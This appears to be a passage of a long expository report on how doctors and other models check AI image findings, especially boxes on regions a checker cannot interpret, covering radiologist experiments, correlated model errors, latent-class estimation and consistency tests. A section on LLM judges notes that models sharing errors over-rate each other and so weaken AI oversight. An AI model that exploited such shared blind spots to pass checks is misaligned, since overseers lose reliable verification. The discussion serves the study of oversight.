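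Such a pointer would have to be right more often than a box always placed on the head of the pancreas, where the cancer was in 64% of the patients in the REDMOD study. A pointer that did clearly better could show a doctor where to put a biopsy needle, though it would not make the tissue inside the box any easier to read.

Other signals may not be confined to any one region of the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists have no known way of doing. On chest X-rays from outside hospitals, the models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Body mass index, disease and breast density did not explain the result. To find the source, the researchers limited the models to certain parts of the image or certain levels of detail, but the models could still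 predict race each time. They could do so even when the images were filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays.

A box normally means that the region inside it is enough to support the claim, and that the claim would fail without that region. A box around a red car meets both conditions. When a model identifies race from an X-ray, many regions seem to be enough on their own, and none is necessary. The model could therefore draw a box almost anywhere without being wrong, but the box would not be informative.

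Some of the evidence may lie in how hospitals take and process X-rays rather than in the body, and a box on a rib or a lung can't show that. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that these technical factors affected the models' predictions of race.

The visual evidence of a patient's sex is easier to locate, but still just as hard for a person to see. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on photographs of the back of the eye. It distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, though eye doctors had considered the task hardly possible. Heat maps of the model's attention mostly highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula (the centre of sharp vision), but there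 seemed to be some signal across the whole retina.

Attention maps are a rough guide, so a later study built the location into the model itself. Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, used a network that scores small patches separately and averages the results. It did as well as a conventional network, which means that small local features are enough. Patches from the optic disc gave mostly evidence for "male", and patches from the macula gave mostly evidence for "female". A box around the optic disc is therefore a truthful pointer to part of the evidence. An eye doctor who follows it will see a healthy optic disc. (People can learn to see some of the difference, as a later section describes.)

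Human experts can also detect abnormalities that they can't locate. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists distinguished abnormal cases from normal ones with a d′ of about 1, but they located the abnormality no better than chance. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a d′ of 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9, about the same as a REDMOD flag. The radiologists in the REDMOD study may have made some of their detections from this kind of impression.

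Evans and colleagues then showed radiologists only the opposite breast, which had no visible sign of cancer. The radiologists' judgements were still better than chance. Breast density alone did not seem to explain this, and the researchers suggest that experts learn to recognise some statistical property spread widely through the tissue.

In that case the evidence and the cancer are in different places. The claim "This woman has breast cancer" can be true, and the healthy-looking breast can be real evidence for it, even though that breast contains no cancer. A box around that breast would correctly show where the evidence lies, but a radiologist who searched the box for a tumour would find nothing and reject a true claim.

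## How people judge boxes whose contents they cannot read

A checker who can't read the contents of a box may accept a false claim because it comes with a box, or dismiss a true one because they see nothing in the box. Doctors make both mistakes in experiments. Few of these experiments involve findings that no one can see, but the doctors vary a lot in how well they read the images, so the results show how checking changes as that skill falls.

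### Wrong advice with no box

Doctors often follow wrong advice even when the image has no markings. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, and each doctor saw six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones.

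Among the non-radiologists, 41.7% followed the wrong advice both times and 17.3% rejected it both times. For radiologists the figures were 27.5% and 28.3%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who followed it both times "susceptible", but the radiologists' results are close to what chance would produce if each had a 50% risk of following any piece of wrong advice. A quarter would then follow it twice, a quarter never, and half once. Nothing they measured about the doctors predicted who would be susceptible, so a hospital probably couldn't solve the problem by identifying those doctors.

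These shares, together with the reported gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, give a rough estimate of what a doctor's acceptance is worth:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Other doctors | 75% | 62% | 1.2 |

An acceptance by the doctors with less training is barely informative, even though they had the whole X-ray in a proper viewer and unlimited time.

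The doctors' opinions of the advice poorly predicted whether they followed it. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the doctors were told that it came from an AI system. Radiologists in that group rated the advice lower than the other radiologists did, but followed it just as often.

### Boxes that were sometimes wrong

An online experiment in 2022 compared boxes with another way of explaining a diagnosis. The participants were 220 doctors in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. They looked at eight chest X-rays and then received a diagnosis for each, supposedly from an AI system. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Some doctors saw a box around the region that supported the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own, with a note that the system had found the two similar.

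| Doctors who gave the right final diagnosis | With a box | With a comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| After right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| After wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors who saw boxes clearly did better than those who saw comparison X-rays when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small enough to be chance, and which group did better varied by case. When the advice for a normal X-ray was pneumonia, only 6 of the 28 doctors who saw a box correctly called it normal, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw a comparison X-ray. In another case, the advice misidentified a broken rib as a lung nodule, and the doctors with boxes did better, though most of them were still wrong.

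Doctors also adopted boxed advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". The doctors did not rate the boxed advice as significantly more useful, and they were no more confident in their answers, so they may not have noticed the boxes' influence.

Still, the boxes seem to have done more than persuade. If they had only made doctors more willing to agree, then under the bell-curve model from earlier sections, a shift big enough to raise agreement with right advice from 85% to 93% would also have raised the error rate after wrong advice from 74% to about 85%. It was 76%. (This treats every wrong answer after wrong advice as an acceptance, although some doctors may have rejected the advice and then made a different mistake.) The broken rib suggests that the extra accuracy came from helping doctors find what they would otherwise have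 missed. When the advice correctly pointed it out, 64% of doctors with a box got the diagnosis right, against 46% with a comparison X-ray. A broken rib is easy to overlook but fairly easy to recognise once someone knows where to look.

The experiment had no group that received advice without any explanation. Part of the gap could therefore come from comparison X-rays that confused people.

Doctors outside radiology benefited from boxes only when the system's advice was correct and its stated confidence was high. The confidence figures were random numbers between 65% and 94%, so they were unrelated to whether a diagnosis was correct. However, the researchers drew tighter boxes for higher numbers, and the tighter boxes may have been what helped. Radiologists, by contrast, benefited from boxes only when the stated confidence was low.

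### When all the advice is right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of adding arrows to the same X-rays. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The gain among 106 radiologists was 3.4 points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the radiologists were already right without arrows, and the arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case.

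However, all the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers scored doctors as accurate when they agreed with it. A doctor who agreed every time without opening an image would have scored 100%. Anything that makes people more likely to agree with the advice will look like an improvement under this scoring.

The experiment gives some indication of how large such an effect can be. The researchers told half the doctors that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The AI label raised accuracy by 4.2 points among the non-radiologists and 3.2 among the radiologists. Neither gain is statistically reliable alone, but the label's effect was significant in the combined analysis. If a label, which can't help anyone see a collapsed lung, can raise accuracy almost as much as an arrow, the arrow's benefit could also come mostly from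 persuasion. Gaube and colleagues deliberately chose correct advice to test an ideal case, and they say that the effect of explanations on wrong advice needs further research.

A smaller test did include wrong predictions. In *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists judged lung nodules with the help of a model that estimates how likely a nodule is to be cancer. They saw either the estimate alone or the estimate with scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of the edge, with or without example images of each feature. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right and tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong.

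These explanations were about as readable as an explanation can be, since they used features that radiologists themselves use instead of boxes. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own criteria, but the explanations still did not protect them from the model's mistakes. Gallée and colleagues suggest keeping the system for development and testing, or using it in practice only to flag cancers that a radiologist may have missed.

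### Cancers that readers dismissed

The opposite mistake is harder to study because it requires boxes on real cancers that readers are inclined to reject. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found some in mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. A first reader, either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system, marked suspicious spots with boxes that looked the same in both cases. Four other radiologists acted as second readers, who kept or dismissed the boxes and could add more. For half of their cases, they learned whether a person or the AI had made the first reading. Each second reader judged both breasts of all 220 women, giving 1,760 verdicts in total.

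When the first reader had correctly flagged a breast, the second reader agreed in 303 of 316 verdicts. When the flag was false, the second reader still agreed in 201 of 394, or about half. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.51, or 1.9, about the same as for the radiologists who read chest X-rays in 2021. A dismissal was much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.08, because second readers rarely dismissed a flag on a cancer.

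The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. Judging from the published rates, that is roughly one in twelve of the AI's correct flags. Prejudice against AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know where the box had come from.

The contents of the boxes are a more likely explanation. When a radiologist draws a box around a cancer, at least one person has already seen something there, and a colleague can probably see it too. An AI's box doesn't give that assurance. The cancers that second readers missed were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly fitting boxes and distraction from the many false alarms may also have contributed. They cite similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial in which radiologists discussing doubtful cases gave less weight to flags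 from the AI than to those from colleagues.

Screening had originally detected all the cancers in this set, so none of the 13 was truly occult. Readers would presumably dismiss far more boxes on cancers that nobody can see.

Studies of older breast-screening software were poorly suited to detecting such dismissals. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* mentions an estimate from 2000 that the software could have prevented 77% of radiologists' misses, but this would require radiologists to accept every correct mark. In the early study where radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, most marks were false, so a high rejection rate was largely appropriate. The study's 49 cancers appear to consist of 41 that radiologists found alone and eight that they accepted after the software marked them. That total would leave out any cancer that the software marked and the radiologist dismissed.

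### What the AI had boxed

After the experiment, two of Sossavi's team went through the AI's 420 boxes and recorded what they could see in each:

| Contents of the box | Boxes | Boxes on a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 121 | 92 (76%) |
| Small calcium deposits | 121 | 16 (13%) |
| Area of increased density | 102 | 3 (3%) |
| Large calcium deposits | 33 | 0 |
| Distorted tissue | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Normal tissue | 23 | 0 |

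Second readers dismissed 63% of the false boxes on large calcium deposits, 46% of those on small deposits, and only 21% of those on benign masses. The table suggests that readers had good reason to be cautious about dismissing boxes on masses, since three-quarters of the boxed masses were cancer and a benign mass can look much like a malignant one. None of the large calcium deposits was cancer, and radiologists know that such deposits are usually harmless.

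Sossavi and colleagues compared cases where the first reading was equally right or wrong, and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made the first reading. They attribute this mainly to second readers correcting the AI's false alarms. Second readers also corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not, so knowing the source seems to encourage scrutiny. But the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to catch, such as a box around a large calcium deposit that few radiologists would have marked, and second readers can catch that kind of mistake only if they can interpret what is in the box.

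### Boxes around normal tissue

The 23 boxes around normal-looking tissue are the closest thing in these experiments to a truly unreadable pointer, and all 23 were false. The model had not detected anything beyond human vision, although it is tempting to assume so when a capable model marks a spot where experts see nothing.

Overall, 28% of the AI's boxes were on cancers, but all 23 boxes around normal-looking tissue were false. If 28% of those had also been on cancers, the chance of all 23 being false would have been less than one in a thousand. For this AI, seeing nothing in a box was therefore a good reason to dismiss it. In general, though, a checker who sees nothing in a box can't tell by looking whether the model made a mistake or detected something the checker can't see.

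This test does not show that unreadable boxes are always mistakes, because it included hardly any occult cancers for the AI to find. Screening had detected the cancers, and the women counted as healthy had remained free of cancer for two years. The two radiologists also labelled the boxes afterwards. If they knew which breasts had cancer, they would have been less likely to describe the tissue in a box on a tumour as normal.

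The sample is also small. With no cancers in 23 boxes, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. In the earlier example, where 1% of people had pancreatic cancer, about 3.8% of REDMOD's flags would be correct. At that rate, 23 flags would include no cancers about 40% of the time.

A model's training is a better clue to whether it can see more than radiologists do. Sossavi's AI learned to outline lesions using radiologists' categories for suspicious findings, so there was little reason to expect it to. REDMOD learned from later diagnoses, and its developers also measured its accuracy against them. A checker can't tell these two situations apart by looking in the box.

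### Judging without the image

A checker who can't read a box could ignore its contents and judge by how common the disease is and how often the model is right. Radiologists find this difficult, even though it requires no perception.

Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists a computer's verdict on a mammogram without showing them the mammogram. The radiologists also received the share of women with cancer, the share of cancers the software catches, and its false alarm rate. On average, they overestimated the chance that the woman had cancer by 30 percentage points.

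Suppose the software detects 95% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. A positive result then means an 8.7% chance of cancer if 0.5% of the women screened have it, and a 50% chance if 5% do. Yet the share of women with cancer had no statistically detectable effect on the radiologists' estimates. They overestimated the risk even when the software detected every cancer and had given a negative result, so that the risk was zero by definition.

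The radiologists were conference volunteers with a few minutes to spare, and they don't normally have to put a number on such risks. Still, the result suggests that people shown the model's error rates next to an unreadable box won't use them properly unless someone does the calculation for them.

### When a box helps and when it only persuades

Broader research on AI advice in medicine is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured whether explaining the AI's advice improved clinicians' performance. It did in five, made no difference in six, and made it worse in two. The explanations included many kinds besides boxes. One of the six was a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients,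 which the review also lists among the studies where wrong advice lowered performance.

Some of this variation could simply reflect how often the advice was right. Let q be the share of advice that is right. Suppose that an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by a percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by b points. The change in overall accuracy is then

q × a − (1 − q) × b

In the 2022 experiment, three-quarters of the advice was correct. Relative to comparison X-rays, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, for an overall gain of 5 points. If only a quarter of the advice had been correct, the same boxes would have made no difference to overall accuracy. When all the advice is correct, as in Gaube's 2023 experiment, any explanation that increases agreement will improve accuracy.

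A box *helps* the checker to the extent that a is larger than b. For a checker who can't read the box and has no other information, a and b are equal, so the box only persuades. Accuracy still rises if the model is right more than half the time. A hospital whose results improved after it added boxes could therefore conclude that its doctors had become better at checking, when they were only deferring more often to a model that is usually right.

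Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", which means that clinicians accept advice only when it deserves trust. They found some signs of this in two studies, where explanations reduced clinicians' trust in the AI when its advice was wrong. But in three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to be misled by wrong advice.

To find out which of these a particular box does, researchers have to include many false boxes and report results for true and false boxes separately. The false boxes should also resemble the model's real mistakes, since a reader who can dismiss a box around a large calcium deposit may be unable to dismiss one around normal-looking tissue. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI systems whose advice the researchers controlled.

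## Using another model as the checker

A checker who cannot read a cited region can rely on a *second perceiver*, a model or expert whose reading the checker trusts in place of their own. For example, a hospital could send a flagged scan to another AI system and accept the claim if that system also reports a tumour. The checker then accepts the claim because the second perceiver agrees with it, rather than because they saw the tumour themselves.

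The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this problem in 2001 as that of a novice who has to choose between experts in a subject the novice doesn't understand. Counting the experts on each side isn't enough, because, as Goldman pointed out, a second expert adds nothing if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right, and the same is true of a second model.

### How much agreement is worth

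Suppose that half of all claims are true and that two models each judge 90% of claims correctly, with the same error rate on true and false claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of claims and both are right on 90% × 90% = 81%. They therefore agree on 82% of claims, and when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (81/82).

Perceivers that tend to be fooled by the same things do worse. If each is wrong on a share e of claims and both are wrong on a share s, then

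share of agreed verdicts that are right = (1 − 2e + s) / (1 − 2e + 2s)

| Both wrong on | They agree on | Agreed verdicts that are right | One perceiver's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of claims (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 5% of claims | 90% | 94.4% | 50% |
| 10% of claims (errors always coincide) | 100% | 90% | 0% |

A single verdict here has a likelihood ratio of 9. A second verdict that agrees multiplies the odds by another 9 if the two models' errors are independent, by 1.9 if both models are wrong on the same 5% of claims, and by 1 if their errors always coincide.

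In this table, agreement becomes less valuable as it becomes more common. Two systems that nearly always agree could both be very accurate or could share nearly all their mistakes, and you can't tell which from their verdicts alone.

In the earlier example, where 1% of people had pancreatic cancer, a REDMOD flag raised the chance of cancer to 3.8%. Suppose a second model with the same sensitivity and specificity flags the same scan. The chance rises to 13% if the two models' errors are independent, but stays at 3.8% if the second model has learned the same signature. A radiologist who sees a normal pancreas can't tell which is the case.

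### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The 90% in this example has to be estimated, but the perceivers' answers can't be marked if nobody can read the evidence. Statisticians can partly solve this problem by inferring accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published a version of this method in 1979 for doctors whose records of the same patients differed. It provisionally treats the majority verdict as the truth and calculates how often each doctor departs from it. It then recalculates the probable truth, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this *latent-class* estimation because the true category is latent, or unobserved.

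Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two groups with different rates of disease. Two tests sort each group into four combinations of results, which gives three independent proportions per group and six in all. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of disease. (The tests have to be equally accurate in both groups.)

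A simpler case with three perceivers shows how this can work. Suppose that each perceiver errs equally often on true and false claims, and that perceivers A and B are right with probabilities a and b. If their errors are independent,

2 × (share of claims on which A and B agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The three possible pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of claims, the left side of each equation is 0.64, so each perceiver is right (1 + √0.64)/2 = 90% of the time. The equations also hold if all three are right only 10% of the time, so one has to assume they do better than chance.

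The method relies on *conditional independence*, meaning that once the truth of a claim is fixed, one perceiver's verdict must not help predict another's. Suppose instead that each perceiver is right 90% of the time but any two are both wrong on 5% of claims. Each pair then agrees on 90% of claims, and the equations give each perceiver an estimated accuracy of 94.7%, which implies an error rate of 5.3% instead of the true 10%. If errors always coincide, the estimated accuracy is 100%.

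Three equations with three unknowns fit perfectly whether or not the perceivers' errors are independent, so the fit gives no warning of dependence. Adding perceivers can expose some kinds of dependence, such as two models that copy each other, but not a tumour that looks healthy to all of them. The votes on that scan are identical to the votes on a healthy scan that everyone judged correctly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much shared errors matter. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority view among 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. All nine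 models agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

The loss can be expressed as an effective number of independent votes. For n perceivers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

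Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors, so nine votes provide only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

### How often models make the same mistake

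*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on questions with known answers, for 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

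In that data, a Llama model that accepts images and the related text-only model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The questions were all text, but two image models built on related language models could well share reasoning errors too, which is a reason for caution when choosing a second model to interpret images.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader accepted any wrong answer that it had also given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in nine judge models, which gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model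 scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that builds on an older one, *error consistency*:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is the rate expected if their errors were independent. For the perceivers in the table that are both wrong on 5% of claims, chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The newer measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

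More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, when two judges that are each right 92% of the time agree, their shared verdict is right 94.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, it would be right 99.2% of the time. Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference in this experiment.

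A second checker has to be accurate as well as independent. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3%.

Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that consensus among independently trained models can be better at picking out correct solutions than process reward models, which developers train to grade each step of a solution. This depends above all on the models' errors being uncorrelated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a case where errors were correlated, and a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least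 one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but someone who didn't know Colombian law could not have told which one, and would have been in the same position as Goldman's novice.

### Several systems on the same scans

All of these experiments used text. Hospitals can choose between several AI systems that read the same kind of scan, but comparisons usually report each system's accuracy separately, which doesn't show whether the systems miss the same cases. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compares its system's results with those of another system on a nearly identical set of mammograms. The highest-scoring tenth of examinations included 38% of interval cancers for one system and 45% for the other. If the two sets of mammograms were the same, the systems together could have caught between 45% and 83%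 of those cancers, depending on how many both caught.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three systems on head CT scans from 3,902 emergency patients in Stockholm, 176 of whom had bleeding in the skull. The systems caught 61%, 64% and 90% of the bleeds.

Their false alarms had different causes. Of the first system's 110 false marks, 85 were on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the nearby blood channels. The second system more often marked ordinary brain tissue, and it put 17 boxes where reviewers could find nothing to explain them. The third, made by Aidoc, had far fewer false marks, most often on meningiomas, a type of tumour. If two of these systems mark the same spot, that is probably good evidence of a bleed.

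Misses overlapped much more than false alarms did, at least between the systems and the radiologists. The first radiologist to read each scan missed 24 bleeds. The second system missed 36% of all bleeds but 21 of those 24, and Aidoc's system missed 10% of all bleeds but 7 of the 24. Järlevi and colleagues remark that people and AI often make non-overlapping errors, which seems truer of the false alarms than of the misses. Agreement between two readers, human or AI, may therefore be much better evidence when both report a bleed than when both report a clear scan.

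The real overlap could be even larger. Järlevi and colleagues counted 3,517 scans as clear without further review because two radiologists and all three systems had called them clear. If all five missed a bleed on one of these scans, all five would be marked correct.

To find such shared misses, researchers need a reference standard that doesn't depend on the same images. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* had one, because doctors had found many of its 454 cancers by other means, such as ultrasound, MRI or physical examination. On the mammograms, radiologists had missed 211 of the cancers and an AI system missed 183. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 85 misses, but they shared 145. The correlation between their misses was 0.54, almost the same as for the three leading language models.

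The AI system found 66 cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 38 that it missed. Size may explain some of these differences. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which people and AI disagreed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those that people missed had a median size of 21 mm.

Some shared misses happen because a few cases are hard for every system. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two companies' systems for finding lung nodules on CT scans. The systems had quite different designs but missed 12.7% and 14.7% of nodules, mostly *ground-glass opacities*, which are hazy patches only slightly denser than the lung around them. In the main group of 100 nodules, these patches accounted for 12 of one system's 13 misses and 11 of the other's 14.

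Suppose that about a third of those 100 nodules were hazy patches, as in the study's second group. If the systems missed nodules at random, they would share about two misses. If their errors were independent within each type of nodule, they would share about four, because the misses are concentrated in a small group of difficult nodules. This difference in difficulty is enough to break conditional independence, even if the systems share no training data or code.

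### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

Software can also check pointers one at a time. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, built such a checker for models that answer questions about videos or follow directions through a building. It works in four stages:

1. The model writes out its reasoning in steps, describing what it sees and when.
2. A language parser extracts the objects, actions, times and positions that each step mentions.
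3. The software finds the matching video frames and runs an object detector, a tracker and an action recogniser on them.
4. It labels the step "supported", "unsupported" or "unverifiable".

A model's score is the share of claims in each step that the detectors confirm, averaged over the verifiable steps. GPT-4o had the highest score, 71.8% on one set of video questions.

Two people annotated 120 steps, and the automatic labels matched theirs 86% of the time. On average, 14.2% of steps were unverifiable. The main reasons were abstract claims (42% of these steps) and objects hidden from view (31%), followed by unclear references and complicated spatial relations. The detectors recognise 80 kinds of object and 400 kinds of action, so a claim about anything else is also unverifiable.

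Rahman and colleagues recognise that checking one perception model with another risks circularity, so they ran several tests for it. They took reasoning that matched the video and introduced errors, such as swapping left and right or changing a red car to a blue one, which lowered scores by 26 to 41 percentage points. Random statements scored 18.3%. Three checkers built on different principles ranked the models in nearly the same order. These results show that the checker responds to what is in the video. But any viewer could catch the planted errors, and three checkers that miss the same things would also produce matching rankings.

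The 86% agreement with people has a similar limit, because it comes from everyday scenes, such as streets and kitchens, that people can interpret by looking. Researchers could not get an equivalent figure for occult pancreatic cancers this way, because annotators looking at the scans would have nothing to base their labels on. The 86% therefore doesn't indicate how well the same checker would perform on pancreatic scans.

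Checkers also differ in how they treat things they can't detect. *Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks an answer into claims and uses SAM3, a model that outlines objects named in text, to look for each object. A vision-language model then uses the results to judge each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient". The system changes the original answer only when the evidence against it is strong. It improved one model's accuracy on questions about everyday objects by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

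To decide whether an object exists, Kestrel checks whether SAM3 found at least one. That is sensible for a chair. If the claim is about an occult tumour, SAM3 will presumably find nothing, and Kestrel may treat that as evidence that there is no tumour. Rahman's checker would label the same claim unverifiable and leave it out of the score. This is safer for the patient, but a model could then get a high score while nobody had checked its most important claims. (A later section covers tests that edit the image to see whether a model judge notices.)

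### A second perceiver with different sensors

Two models can make the same mistakes because they read the same scan. If random noise makes a healthy pancreas look abnormal, both may flag it, and if a tumour leaves no trace in the X-ray measurements, neither can find it. Training the models on different data can't fix this, though it helps with other shared errors. A model trained at other hospitals is less likely to have learned the quirks of the same scanners, but it could still mistake signs of age for signs of cancer, because older people get more cancer everywhere. A model trained on boxes that another model drew (discussed later) may also inherit that model's mistakes.

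A different sensor takes a new measurement. Ultrasound measures how tissue reflects sound, and MRI measures how hydrogen atoms in the tissue respond to magnetic fields, so noise in an X-ray image affects neither. Similarly, ground that absorbs infrared light much as methane does could lead two models reading the same satellite image to falsely detect methane, but it wouldn't affect an instrument that samples the air.

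*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 breast cancers that screening had missed in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers. MRI found nine, while an AI tool that read the original mammograms marked the right spot in only three. The comparison is biased towards MRI, because doctors diagnosed the cancers a median of 239 days after the mammogram and some had probably grown by then. Still, the AI tool found few of the missed cancers by rereading the same mammograms.

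If the checker can't read an MRI scan either, they still have to trust that the second sensor is accurate and that it examined the right place at about the right time. They also have to trust that its errors are reasonably independent of the first sensor's. Different physics makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a very small tumour is hard for most sensors to detect.

Ideally, the second reader should not know the first reader's result. In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers could see the first reader's boxes. Of the 45 cancers the second readers missed, the first reader had also missed 32. Those cancers may have been hard to see, but the absence of a box may also have discouraged a closer look.

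Disagreement is harder to interpret. If REDMOD flags a patient and an MRI scan shows nothing, REDMOD may have raised a false alarm, or the cancer may be too small for MRI to detect. To judge which is more likely, doctors need to know how often MRI detects cancer in patients whom REDMOD correctly flags. Someone has to find out which flagged patients really had cancer, because comparing the two results isn't enough to work that out.

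## Errors that show without understanding the image

A checker who can't confirm a claim can sometimes still tell that it is false. If a model reports a nodule in the left lung but draws the box around the patient's shoulder, the checker can see that something is wrong without being able to recognise a nodule. This kind of check, a *consistency test*, compares a claim with other claims, other views or known facts, so it requires neither training in reading the image nor a second perceiver.

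### Why refuting is easier than confirming

A good consistency test passes nearly all true claims and fails some false ones. Suppose it passes 99% of true claims and 50% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 for a failure and 0.99/0.50, or about 2, for a pass. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the chance that the claim is true to 2%, while a pass raises it only to 66%.

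A pass is weak evidence that a claim is true because false claims can easily have plausible details. A box around a real nodule in the left lung will be inside that lung, but so will a box around a blood vessel there that a model mistakes for a nodule. For a pass to be as strong evidence as a failure is here, the test would have to reject about 98% of false claims, which is unlikely for a test that ignores what is in the box.

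*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) formalizes the logic. If a relation P holds between some inputs, a relation Q must hold between the true answers, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one is wrong, but the rule doesn't identify which. Answers that satisfy Q may also all be wrong.

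When Q has no exceptions, a failure proves there is an error. Most tests on images do have exceptions, because bodies vary and bounding boxes are imprecise.

### Place, size and number

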